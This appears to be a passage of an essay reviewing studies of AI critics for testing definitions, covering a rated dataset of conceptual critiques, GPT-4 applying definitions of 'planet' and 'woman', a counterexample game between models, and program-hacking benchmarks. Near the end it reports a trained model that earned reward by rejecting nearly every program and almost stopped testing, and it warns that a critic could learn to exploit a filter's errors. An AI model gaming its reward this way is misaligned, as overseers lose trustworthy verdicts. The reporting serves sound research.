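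All the strong models were better at checking solutions than at finding them, including the two whose criticism was useless to the judge, so a wide generation–verification gap was not enough to make a critic useful. The critic also had to know something that the judge didn't, and the judge had to check it. Because there were only five pairs and these two conditions failed together, the study can't show whether one matters more than the other. Elasky and colleagues also say they have not shown that the result applies to tasks without a clear way to check answers.

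A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that argued for its own solution helped less. If human judges are similar, someone judging a definition should get more from one good criticism than from a long exchange or a second defence of the definition. But she will need to work through the criticism herself. If she accepts "this definition includes sea turtles" without checking it, she makes the same mistake as the unsuccessful judges.

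### Several judges, one critique

An organisation might ask several people to judge the same definition and give them all the same critique. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. The researchers recruited four new people and gave each of them the same critique by ChatGPT 5.1, which discussed the paper's strengths and weaknesses but gave no score. The new reviewers gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6.

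One possible explanation is anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first assessment they see. Wang and colleagues suggest that the long list of strengths and weaknesses may have pulled everyone's scores towards the middle. But this test involved only one paper and four people, and there are other explanations. The researchers chose the paper partly because the original reviewers disagreed so much, so four new reviewers would probably have disagreed less even without the critique. Two of the new reviewers also never looked at the paper, so their scores could reflect only what the critique told them.

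It is also unclear whether the narrower range was worse, since nobody knows what score the paper deserved. All four people said the task was easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved their work. But they might not have noticed if the critique distorted their scores. When four people use the same critique to judge a definition, the practical danger is that someone counts their similar verdicts as four independent opinions.

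The study also shows that the same critique can lead to very different verdicts. The researchers asked ChatGPT what score each original reviewer's written comments implied, without showing it the real scores. It suggested a 6 for the reviewer who had given the paper a 3. When they asked ChatGPT to score the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8, although the people who read that critique gave the paper 5s and a 6.

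### What carries over to definitions

The studies of summaries and code give some reason to think that a critic would help people find defects in definitions that can be stated. It is less clear how well people would recognise unsound criticisms of definitions, because they often have less to check them against, perhaps only their own view of a case. A reader can compare a criticism of a summary with the original passage, and a programmer can run the code. Recchia and colleagues had experts verify the right answers to their questions.

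A counterexample rests on two claims, one easier to check than the other. Suppose a critic objects that the definition "a lie is a false statement made in order to deceive" wrongly excludes Ana, who tried to mislead Ben about the shop but accidentally told him the truth. The critic is claiming that the definition excludes what Ana said and that she lied. Anyone can confirm the first claim by reading the definition, since her statement was true. If a critic got that wrong, people would probably notice, much as the contractors noticed many of the invented bugs. But they can't look up whether Ana lied, because the case is made up and there are no further facts to discover, and thoughtful people disagree about it.

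That disagreement would also make it harder to train the critic. Researchers could plant a flaw in a definition that nobody disputes, for example by deleting "greater than 1" from "a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself". The definition would then include 1, so raters could agree on what a good critique should say. But with a concept like lying, raters who think Ana lied would reward the criticism and others would mark it down, so the critic would learn whichever view was more common among raters. This might be acceptable for a conceptual analysis, but in an explication it could teach the critic to object to every departure from ordinary usage, including useful ones.

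Saunders and colleagues say that on subjective tasks, where people want different things, every answer may be open to fair criticism. They also think a critic is useful for such tasks, because people can choose the criticisms that matter to them without having to find them all. A biologist and a fishmonger could read the same list of objections to a definition of "fish" and reasonably act on different ones.

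Anchoring is also harder to correct when people judge definitions than when they check code. If a critic persuades a programmer that working code has a bug, she can run it to check. But if it persuades a judge that Ana lied, the judge's own view of the case is the evidence, and she has no separate test to show that the critic influenced it. One precaution would be to describe the case neutrally and ask for her verdict before she sees the definition or the critic's opinion. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues also answered before they talked to the AI, and many still moved towards its answer afterwards. Recording the early verdict therefore wouldn't stop the critic from influencing her, but it would show where she had changed her mind.

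## Can people and models tell good conceptual criticism from bad?

In the studies of summaries and code, researchers could check people's judgements because someone had planted the flaws. For a contested concept such as lying, there is usually no such answer key. Premise 3 of the argument for AI help is that a judge can still tell sound criticisms from unsound ones, and more reliably than she can judge the definition unaided. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on the first part of this premise in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They rated hundreds of criticisms of philosophical and political positions by hand and compared their ratings with language models' ratings.

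### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues study conceptual questions, which people have to settle mainly by argument, as in Carlsmith's conceptual research. One of their examples, whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept, is a question about a definition.

Their main thesis is that arguments about these questions are easier to evaluate than the conclusions. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that our moral reactions sometimes seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that the first objection is more central, that the second is harder to dispute, and that the second hardly matters if Alice was only talking about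 finite amounts.

As evidence for the thesis, Cooper and colleagues point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but both sides often agree that the same arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This supports the thesis only partly, because two philosophers can agree that an argument belongs in a textbook but disagree about whether it works, which is what a judge reading a criticism needs to know.

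The dataset is a better test because the raters had to score how well each criticism succeeds. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, which come from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and other sources. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people produced 1,458 ratings, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated nearly everything. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average, and some took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the post that announced the dataset. Raters didn't see who or what had written a critique, though they could often tell when a model had written it.

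Each critique gets seven scores between 0 and 1:

- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- Correctness: how much of the critique is true, including any side remarks.
- Clarity: how precisely a careful reader can work out what it means.
- Dead weight: how much of it adds nothing to the argument, so that 0 is best.
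- Single issue: whether it sticks to one objection, which is not a measure of quality.
- Overall: how good it is, starting from strength multiplied by centrality and adjusting for things like insight, errors and padding.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe how things are. One position in the dataset claims to refute them:

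1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows, and both premises look like descriptions. The first is about what someone believes, and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

One critique's objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". All three people who rated this critique gave it 1 for centrality and clarity, but 0 to 0.1 for strength and 0 to 0.05 overall. Premise 1 mentions an obligation without claiming that anybody has one. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can still agree that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise, just as someone who doesn't believe the moon is made of cheese can agree that Tom believes it is.

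The "ought" actually comes in through premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a substantial moral claim. Another critique made this point, and the same three people gave it overall scores between 0.95 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, rated the bad critique 0.9. It recognised that premise 1 describes a belief, but wrote that the premise covertly introduces an "ought" through the content of the belief, and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues say this was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, but that it was of a fairly typical kind, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. They could prevent some but not all of these mistakes with techniques such as putting examples of rated critiques in the prompt.

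The bad critique is easy to believe partly because its conclusion is right. The argument does fail to get an "ought" from an "is", so a judge who accepted the critique would be right to reject the argument, but for a bad reason. If she made the same kind of mistake about a definition and then tried to repair the definition, she would rewrite a condition that was fine and leave the faulty one in place.

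### How well models rank criticisms

To compare models, Cooper and colleagues mainly use a measure called the weighted pairwise ranking error. It takes two critiques of the same position and asks whether the model puts them in the same order as the human expert. If the expert's overall scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, with *r*₁ higher, the model's loss is:

- 0 if it also scores the first critique higher
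- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if it scores the second higher
- half of *r*₁ − *r*₂ if it gives them equal scores

They average the loss over each position's pairs, then over all positions. Suppose an expert scores three critiques 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model swaps the last two. Its loss is 0.3 on that pair and zero on the other two, so its error for the position is 0.1. Mixing up a good critique and a worthless one adds much more to the error than mixing up two that are nearly equal.

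On 856 pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest error, at 0.080, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. Random guessing had an error of 0.173, and a few small models did no better. The best models of 2025 could therefore tell better criticisms from worse much of the time, but their error was still nearly half that of random guessing.

Letting a model reason at length before answering made no consistent difference:

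| Model | Error without extra thinking | Error with extra thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

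A low ranking error can also hide a mistake that would matter to someone judging a definition. If Opus 4 had given the good critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument 0.95, its 0.9 for the bad one would have cost it nothing, because the order would have been right. But a judge often has only one criticism in front of her and needs to know whether it is any good. Models did worse at this. Cooper and colleagues report that only a few of the leading models predicted the overall scores better than someone who gave every critique the dataset's average, a little over 0.3. (They measured this by squared error, which punishes a few big mistakes heavily.)

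Newer models do better. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers from the same project report a ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it reasoned before answering and 0.065 when it didn't, so reasoning seems to have helped here. The sample was small, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

The dataset has also grown, to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, reports results on it as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' own ratings are noisy, the best achievable score is probably about 85. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) say that the best models were still well below that in August 2026, and loosely estimate that models will start to reach it in about a year. By contrast,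 Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions right on the same team's multiple-choice test of decision theory, which has correct answers. The gap would fit with models learning best where someone can mark their answers, though the decision theory test might just be easier.

A judge who uses an AI critic will mostly read criticisms written by a model, and these may be especially hard for another model to screen. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports results on 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, rated 29% of the model-written ones at 0.9 or higher, but only 10% of those written by people. It may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good argument. However, the researchers chose some of the model-written critiques because other AI judges had disagreed about them or overrated them, so Qwen might overrate a smaller share of an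 ordinary batch.

After the researchers trained Qwen on the expert ratings, it gave none of the 100 bad critiques a score that high. It kept most of its overall improvement when they reworded the critiques, so it had not just learned to give a certain style low scores. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a second model to filter a critic's output before a person sees it. But the researchers expect problems if developers then reward a critic for passing such a filter, since the critic could learn to exploit the filter's mistakes.

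### How far the raters agreed

All of these scores treat the human ratings as correct, so they are only as good as those ratings. To test the ratings, four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of the critiques. The group then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a rating only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not because others disagreed.

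For this test, Cooper and colleagues measured the average gap between two sets of ratings, with the overall score counting for half and the other scores for the rest. Raters were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average before the discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 away afterwards. GPT-5 was 0.169 away.

That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because each person's final ratings are part of the average. But people also agreed with each other more than GPT-5 agreed with them when the researchers compared individual raters. On 209 critiques that both Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper had rated, his ratings were 0.139 away from her first ones, while GPT-5's were 0.208 away. The figures for two other raters were similar. So people can rate conceptual criticisms fairly consistently, at least if they are experts with a detailed rubric and plenty of time. But these four raters wrote the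 paper together and may share assumptions that a wider group would not.

Consistent ratings of criticisms are not enough to support premise 3, which is that judging a criticism is more reliable than judging the definition. The dataset doesn't include any ratings of the positions themselves. Cooper and colleagues mention one critique on which raters agreed closely about its strength even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. This is what we would expect if the thesis is right, but it is a single case. A proper test would have the same people rate both the definitions and the criticisms, then compare how much they agreed about each.

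Most of the hard disagreements were about what a text meant. In one case, the raters couldn't agree on the main conclusion of a blog post, so they couldn't agree on how central an attack on one of its assumptions was. Raters also disagreed about how much credit to give when a language model made a good point and then added an explanation that suggested the model hadn't understood the point.

They also disagreed about whether a criticism was "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know it already. For example, telling Carnap that his definition of *piscis* excludes whales would be no criticism, since he knew that and had accepted it. But a judge who sees only the definition can't tell what its author had considered. Cooper and colleagues think ratings are easier when the position comes with more context. A proposer could supply some by listing the odd cases she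 knows about and accepts.

After the discussion, three large disagreements remained, and one was about a definition of freedom. The position is that a lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic imagines two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs the government removed just after birth. Under the definition, the first person is free to walk and the second is not, although neither has ever been able to. The critic finds this implausible and concludes that freedom depends on a person's situation, not on how it came about.

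All four raters gave the critique 1 for centrality. Three scored it between 0.70 and 0.78 overall, but Cooper scored it 0.35. They disagreed about how convincing the case was, much as people might disagree about whether Ana lied to Ben. Cooper and colleagues say that clashes of intuition like this were a much smaller problem than differences of interpretation. Such clashes might be more common with definitions, where a criticism is often just a case and a claim about what to call it.

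A judge could also improve by taking a second look at her own ratings. Before the group discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings of the 52 critiques, and her average distance from the group's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best AI judges' ratings while she did this, but she thought they helped much less than the second look.

### From ratings to a verdict

Raters often couldn't separate strength from centrality, two of the seven scores. Suppose a critic objects that a voting system lacks a trivial property, which the critic calls extremely important. One rater might take the target to be the claim that the system has every important property, which is central but which the critique does nothing to refute. Another might take the target to be the claim that the system has this one property, which the critique refutes completely but which isn't central. Both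 ratings are reasonable, and both give a low product of strength and centrality. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare raters or score models.

The same thing happens with definitions. Take "a fish is a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", proposed for use in zoology, and this invented criticism: "The definition makes sea turtles fish. It also wrongly excludes whales, which people have long called fish. Nature is always more complicated than a definition." Under the rubric, a rater might score it like this (the scores are invented too):

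| Score | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | The target is whether the definition sorts animals correctly, which is its whole job. |
| Strength | 0.6 | Sea turtles are a real mistake, but a condition about gills would exclude them. Whales are no mistake in zoology. |
| Correctness | 0.7 | The claim that whales are *wrongly* excluded is false for this purpose. |
| Clarity | 1 | A reader can easily tell what each objection is. |
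| Dead weight | 0.3 | The last sentence would apply to any definition. |
| Single issue | 0 | Turtles and whales are separate objections. |
| Overall | 0.5 | The product is 0.6, less a little for the error and the padding. |

Another rater might say that the critique attacks only the claim that the definition handles turtles correctly. She would give it 1 for strength, because it refutes that claim, and 0.6 for centrality, because turtles are one easily repaired case. The product is again 0.6.

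The product still depends on what the rater thinks the definition is for. If the proposer meant to state exactly what people call a fish, sea turtles refute the definition, and the product should be close to 1. Under the rubric, raters give the most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, here the zoological one. This rule makes ratings more consistent, but a judge who knows the proposer's aim should go by that aim instead.

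Even with perfect ratings, she would not know whether to accept the definition. Under the rubric, a product of 0.4 means that someone who had fully accepted the position should become 40% less confident in it. Suppose a critic produces five criticisms with that score. She should still be about 60% confident if they all make the same point in different words, but only about 8% confident (0.6⁵) if they are independent. She can't tell from the ratings which is the case, because the rubric has raters score each criticism as if they had never thought of any other.

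The dataset also has no scores for reasons in favour of a position, but a judge usually has to compare a definition with its rivals. If she is choosing between three definitions of poverty, each may face a criticism that deserves a score of 0.5. She then has to decide which fault matters least for her purpose.

Cooper and colleagues claim that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions. They point out, correctly, that people normally reach conclusions about philosophy by thinking of arguments and weighing them. But their evidence for the first thesis is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. If both sides of a philosophical debate can recognise the important arguments and the debate still goes on for generations, then agreeing about the arguments is not enough to settle it.

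## Testing a definition against cases

In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what one owes. Socrates asks about a man who lends a friend a weapon, goes mad and then demands it back. Returning the weapon would repay the debt, but it would not be just, so the definition fails. A model could help people run tests like this by applying a definition to cases that people have already sorted and comparing the results, or by inventing cases that the definition might sort wrongly.

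### Carnap's robot

Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, recounts a thought experiment that Carnap published in 1955. An investigator gives a robot a definition and a description of some individual, and the robot answers whether the individual falls under the definition. Allen built a version of this robot from GPT-4 and tried it on three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman". His cases came from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain. For each definition, he took four steps:

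1. He picked 50 things at random that Wikidata lists under the concept and 50 related things that it doesn't. The non-planets were other objects too small to be stars. The people in the second group for "woman" were men, non-binary people and trans men, according to Wikidata.
2. He gave GPT-4 the definition and a summary of the thing's Wikipedia page. He asked it to argue that the thing falls under the concept, using only the definition.
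3. He showed GPT-4 its own argument and asked for a verdict, "positive" or "negative". If it didn't have enough information, it was supposed to answer "negative".
4. He compared the verdicts with Wikidata and read GPT-4's argument wherever the two disagreed.

One of the definitions was the one that the International Astronomical Union (IAU) adopted on 24 August 2006. It counts a celestial body as a planet if the body:

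- (a) "is in orbit around the Sun",
- (b) has enough mass for its own gravity to give it "a hydrostatic equilibrium (nearly round) shape", and
- (c) "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

Pluto is round and orbits the Sun, so it fails only on condition (c). A draft from eight days earlier did not have that condition, and it let a planet orbit any star, as long as the planet was not itself a star or a satellite of another planet.

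Allen's third definition of "planet" came from the Oxford English Dictionary (OED). For "woman", he used three definitions. The OED's is "adult female human being", Haslanger's is based on social position, and the one from Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms, is based on whether an adult identifies as a woman.

| Concept | Definition | In Wikidata's list, but GPT-4 excluded it | Not in the list, but GPT-4 included it | Kappa |
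|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | IAU, final | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Planet | IAU, draft | 1 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Planet | OED | 1 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Woman | Homosaurus | 0 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Woman | Haslanger | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Woman | OED | 2 | 2 | 0.92 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of verdicts. It is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as by chance. All six scores are high, and the best and worst definitions of each concept are only two cases apart, so the ranking means little.

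### Who was wrong?

GPT-4 and Wikidata differed in 18 cases in total. Allen read the arguments and attributed 12 of these mismatches to Wikidata, six to GPT-4 and none to a definition.

Some of his decisions are easy to accept. Wikidata listed a brown dwarf as a planet, and GPT-4 rejected it under all three definitions. Brown dwarfs are not planets, so Wikidata was probably wrong. But three of GPT-4's verdicts contradicted its own arguments. It also misread Haslanger's condition about subordinate social positions and suggested that an Austrian politician probably met it because she had been governor of Styria.

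Other mismatches are harder to attribute to one source. Three of the four mismatches for the OED's definition were small bodies in the outer solar system, which GPT-4 counted as planets and Wikidata did not. Allen attributed these to Wikidata. But the OED's definition starts with "Any of various rocky or gaseous bodies" that go around the Sun, so the mismatches could also mean that its wording is too broad. If the aim is to test whether the definition captures what astronomers mean by "planet", the problem is probably its wording.

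A mismatch shows that the definition, the record and the model can't all be right. A person has to decide which one to change, and her choice will depend on what she wants the definition for. The list of mismatches is still useful, because she has to think about only a few cases instead of a hundred.

### Was GPT-4 using the definitions?

The high scores are a reason for doubt. Only eight known bodies meet all three of the IAU's conditions, but Allen's sample contained 50 things listed as planets in Wikidata. At least 42 of them should have failed, but GPT-4 rejected only one. If it had followed the definition's wording exactly, its kappa would have been at most 0.16 instead of 0.96.

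GPT-4 presumably took "the Sun" to mean whatever star a planet orbits, or relied on background information about planets. A sensible human reader might do the same, and Allen calls the word "Sun" a problem in the definition. But a test should reveal such a problem, and the model's charitable reading hid it. GPT-4 was also inconsistent, because one reason it gave for rejecting the brown dwarf was that the description didn't include an orbit around the Sun.

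Haslanger's definition raises a similar doubt. It defines a woman as someone whom society subordinates because of bodily features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. A short summary of an actor's career is unlikely to mention any of this, and GPT-4 was supposed to answer "negative" when information was missing. It still classified 48 of the 50 women as meeting the definition. Its answers may have relied on an assumption that society subordinates women, or mostly on the ordinary meaning of "woman" rather than Haslanger's definition.

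Someone repeating the test could replace "planet" with an invented word, so that the model can rely only on the three conditions. She could also include an obviously bad definition. If "a planet is a large object" also scored 0.9, she couldn't use the scores to tell good definitions from bad ones. Models newer than GPT-4 may follow definitions more closely, but she would still need to check whether they do.

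### Definitions that are meant to change the records

Suppose the robot applied every definition exactly. Agreement with the records would then be good evidence for a conceptual analysis, provided that the records reflect how people use the concept. It would be poor evidence for an explication that is meant to change that use. Records from 2005 would have listed Pluto as a planet, so the IAU's definition would have lost a point for a change the astronomers had chosen to make. Haslanger's definition implies that a fully just society would have no women, and no sample of people from existing societies can test that.

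Allen's later abstract, *Carnap's Robot Redux*, suggests using the method in the other direction. Once people have settled on a new definition, they could use its mismatches to decide which records to edit. Search engines rely on databases like Wikidata, so these edits might help a new concept catch on.

Someone who has not yet accepted the definition can use the same list to see what it would change. A head teacher could apply a proposed tardiness rule to last year's register and see which students it would newly count as tardy. This helps her even if the records contain mistakes, since she is only asking whether she would be happy with the changes.

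Even for a conceptual analysis, a random sample will often miss the interesting cases, so someone has to search for them deliberately. If a definition misclassifies 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A sample can also leave a whole condition untested. Few children have Wikipedia pages, so a definition of "woman" that left out "adult" would probably have scored about as well as the OED's.

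### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one person defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first repairs the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, half nouns and half verbs. For "friend", he wrote "A person you like who also likes you". In each round, one model described a realistic case that the current definition would classify wrongly, and another model, or another copy of the same one, revised the definition. The revising model was told not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial, or just list exceptions.

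There were two versions:

- In the mixed version, the experiment switched at random between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each chain ran for 50 rounds, and there were six chains for each concept, or 6,000 rounds altogether.
- In the other version, Claude Opus 4.5 played against itself. Each chain ran for ten rounds, again with six chains for each concept, or 1,200 rounds altogether.

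To check whether the counterexamples were valid, five people rated 60 of them, three for each concept, from the first half of the Opus chains. The raters were Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students, and they didn't know which round a case came from. They called a counterexample valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case, and invalid if the definition handled the case correctly or the case was too confused or unrealistic to count. Opus also rated the same 60 counterexamples.

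Even early in a chain, the human raters accepted an average of only 32% of the counterexamples from a leading model of late 2025, while Opus accepted 60%.

### Poker and make-believe

One chain began with "A game is an activity done for fun". The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself. All five people and Opus accepted it, because poker is a game whether or not this player is having fun.

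The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which the repaired definition excluded. Four of the five people thought this kind of play isn't a game, so the definition was right to exclude it. The fifth thought it was plausibly a game. Opus accepted the counterexample and added that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call such play a game.

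Opus may be right about ordinary speakers, since parents do talk about children's games of make-believe. The raters were academics in philosophy and linguistics, and a group of parents might have voted the other way. But an appeal to unnamed psychologists could also sway an unsure judge, who couldn't easily check it.

In the make-believe case, people disagreed about what to call the activity. In other cases, they had trouble with what the definition implied. One definition of "neighbor" required "close proximity", and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbor lives two miles away. The people and Opus all rejected the counterexample because two miles can be close in the countryside. A definition of "accuse" included the phrase "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother who tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted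 this as a counterexample. One thought that the mother was accusing the child and that the definition correctly covered the case. The last said it depends on whether the definition requires the speaker to say that the act was wrong or only to mention an act that was in fact wrong.

The definition "a false statement made in order to deceive" clearly excludes true statements, but it is less clear what a phrase like "close proximity" excludes. A model can invent any number of cases that fall in the unclear region. These cases don't refute a definition that uses the phrase, but if a judge keeps having to ask what the phrase means, the definition fails Carnap's test of exactness.

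### How far the raters agreed

Five people and Opus judged the same 60 cases, which gives 300 comparisons between a person's verdict and Opus's. They disagreed in 108 of these. In 96 of the disagreements, the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted, and in the other 12 the person accepted one that Opus rejected. People agreed with Opus about 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only about 47% of the time when it accepted one.

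Opus could therefore work as a first filter. If it had screened these 60 counterexamples, a judge would have had only 36 to read, and those 36 received about seven eighths of the votes that people cast for "valid". A typical rater would still have rejected about half of them. Opus may also have rated the cases more generously because another copy of Opus had written them.

People didn't agree very well with one another either. Each pair gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the cases, but two people who each accepted 32% of the cases at random would agree 56% of the time, because each would reject most of them. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for the ten pairs of people. It was 0.42 between Opus and the majority verdict of the five people.

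The higher figure doesn't show that Opus judges better than the people, because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks and most raters would agree with it better than with another single rater. Kappa between Opus and each person ranged from 0.23 to 0.46. The people and Opus also rated how important each counterexample was, from a trivial edge case to a fundamental flaw, and the people's combined scores correlated moderately with Opus's (0.59). Drucker and Mahowald conclude that some counterexamples really are better than others and that raters can partly tell which.

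This evidence supports the argument for AI help less than someone judging a definition would want. Premise 3 of that argument is that she can judge a criticism more reliably than the definition. The raters were all trained, and a single concrete case ought to be the easiest kind of criticism to judge, yet some pairs agreed barely more often than chance. The raters didn't rate the definitions, so they might have agreed about those even less. They also gave their verdicts separately and often briefly, without the long discussions that brought Cooper and colleagues' raters closer together.

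### More rounds, longer definitions

The share of its own counterexamples that Opus accepted fell quickly over the ten rounds, from 69% in the first to 42–50% in the second and third and 17–30% in the sixth to tenth. In the mixed chains, it accepted 48% in the first round and 9% in the last. For the 60 cases, people accepted about half as many counterexamples as Opus did. If that ratio held throughout, only about one in eight counterexamples from the later rounds of the Opus chains was good.

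The definitions in the mixed chains grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Opus's rating of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its rating of their accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. Drucker and Mahowald say the later definitions increasingly read like lists of special cases, even though the instructions forbade that.

Fewer good counterexamples could be a sign of success, since a better definition has fewer faults to find. That may explain part of the early drop, when accuracy was still rising, but it can't easily explain the rest, because accuracy then stayed flat for more than forty rounds. The setup probably made things worse, because in every round one model had to offer a counterexample, whether or not it had a good one, and another had to change the definition in response. A bad counterexample could therefore lead the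 second model to add a clause that fixed no real fault.

A person using a model this way can avoid some of the trouble by letting it report that it found nothing, and by throwing out bad counterexamples before anyone revises the definition. Most of the benefit will probably come in the first few rounds. Giving the models the whole history of a chain didn't help. Opus accepted 35% of the counterexamples when the models had the history and 36% when they had only the current definition.

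Some concepts were much easier to attack than others. Averaged over the six Opus chains, Opus accepted 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbor" and 52% for "forgive", but only 12% for "mistake" and 15% for "cheat". The results for "expert" suggest that a judge shouldn't take a low figure as a sign that a definition is nearly right. Opus accepted only 23% of the counterexamples to definitions of "expert", yet the definitions never stabilized. The condition that an expert must understand principles, rather than just know a lot, appeared or disappeared about four times per chain. By contrast, almost every chain for "forgive" kept the condition that the person gives up resentment.

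The example of "expert" may weaken premise 4, that a critic's failure to find a sound criticism is good evidence for the definition. A model that could rarely find a valid counterexample to definitions of "expert" also couldn't decide what the definition should be. It may have failed more because the concept is hard than because the definitions were good.

Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play the game, so their results don't show that models are worse at it than people. A group of graduate students might also run out of good counterexamples by the sixth round. Philosophers have improved some definitions, but they had decades to do it and could ignore objections that didn't interest them. Apart from the 60 cases that people rated, every score came from Opus, including the accuracy scores, which stayed flat. No one tested whether reading the counterexamples helped people decide which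 definitions to accept.

### Counterexamples to programs

Programmers look for counterexamples too. A program should give the right output for every allowed input, so one input that makes it fail shows that it is wrong. In programming contests, people "hack" each other's programs by finding such inputs.

In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked models to find counterexamples to programs known to be wrong. The best system succeeded for fewer than 9% of the programs, although, judging by its rating as a programmer, it could have solved about 48% of the same problems from scratch. These models were apparently better at writing programs than at criticizing them, which counts against the argument for premise 2, that criticizing is easier than writing.

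That result is now out of date. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models up to five attempts at each program, with feedback after each. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, broke 65% of the programs when it reasoned before answering and 24% when it didn't. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures without repeated attempts. GPT-5.5 broke 77% to 92% of the faulty programs, depending on the test set, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% to 94%. All three projects used different programs, so these numbers don't measure progress exactly, but the change since 2025 is too large to be explained by that difference alone.

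Models might improve as quickly at finding counterexamples to definitions, but there is a reason to expect slower progress. A counterexample has to pass three checks, and for a program, a computer can do all of them:

| What has to be true | For a program | For a definition |
|---|---|---|
| The case is allowed | A checking program confirms that the input follows the rules. | A person decides whether the case makes sense. |
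| We know the right answer | A trusted solution supplies it. | A person decides what to call the case. |
| The answer under test is wrong | The computer runs the faulty program and compares the outputs. | A person works out what the definition implies. |

Because a computer can run these checks millions of times, developers can reward a model only for counterexamples that work. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded a model just for saying correctly whether a program was right or wrong. Most of the programs were wrong, so the model could do well by rejecting nearly everything, and it almost stopped running tests. They then withheld most of the reward for rejecting a wrong program unless the model also produced an input that made the program fail. After this training, the model found such inputs for 63% of the faulty programs, up from 41%.

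Nobody can yet train a definition critic like this on contested concepts, because the only check is another person's or model's opinion. If developers rewarded a model for counterexamples that Opus 4.5 accepts, it could learn to write more cases like the make-believe one. They could instead train a critic on mathematical concepts, where a computer can often work out both what the definition implies and what the right answer is.

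Experts also agree much more about programs. Deng and colleagues asked three competitive programmers to check 400 of their model's explanations of why a program was correct or what was wrong with it. They worked separately at first and gave the same verdict on all 400. The philosophers' highest kappa with one another was 0.38.

Programs also show that a good critic's failure to find a counterexample can be strong evidence, although Deng and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove that a program works. In the harder of two sets of contest programs, only a third were correct, but when GPT-5.5 judged one of them correct, it was right 91% of the time. We know the 91% figure because the contest's official tests had already shown which programs were correct. There is no such record for definitions of "expert" or "game", so no one can say how reliable a model's approval of one is.

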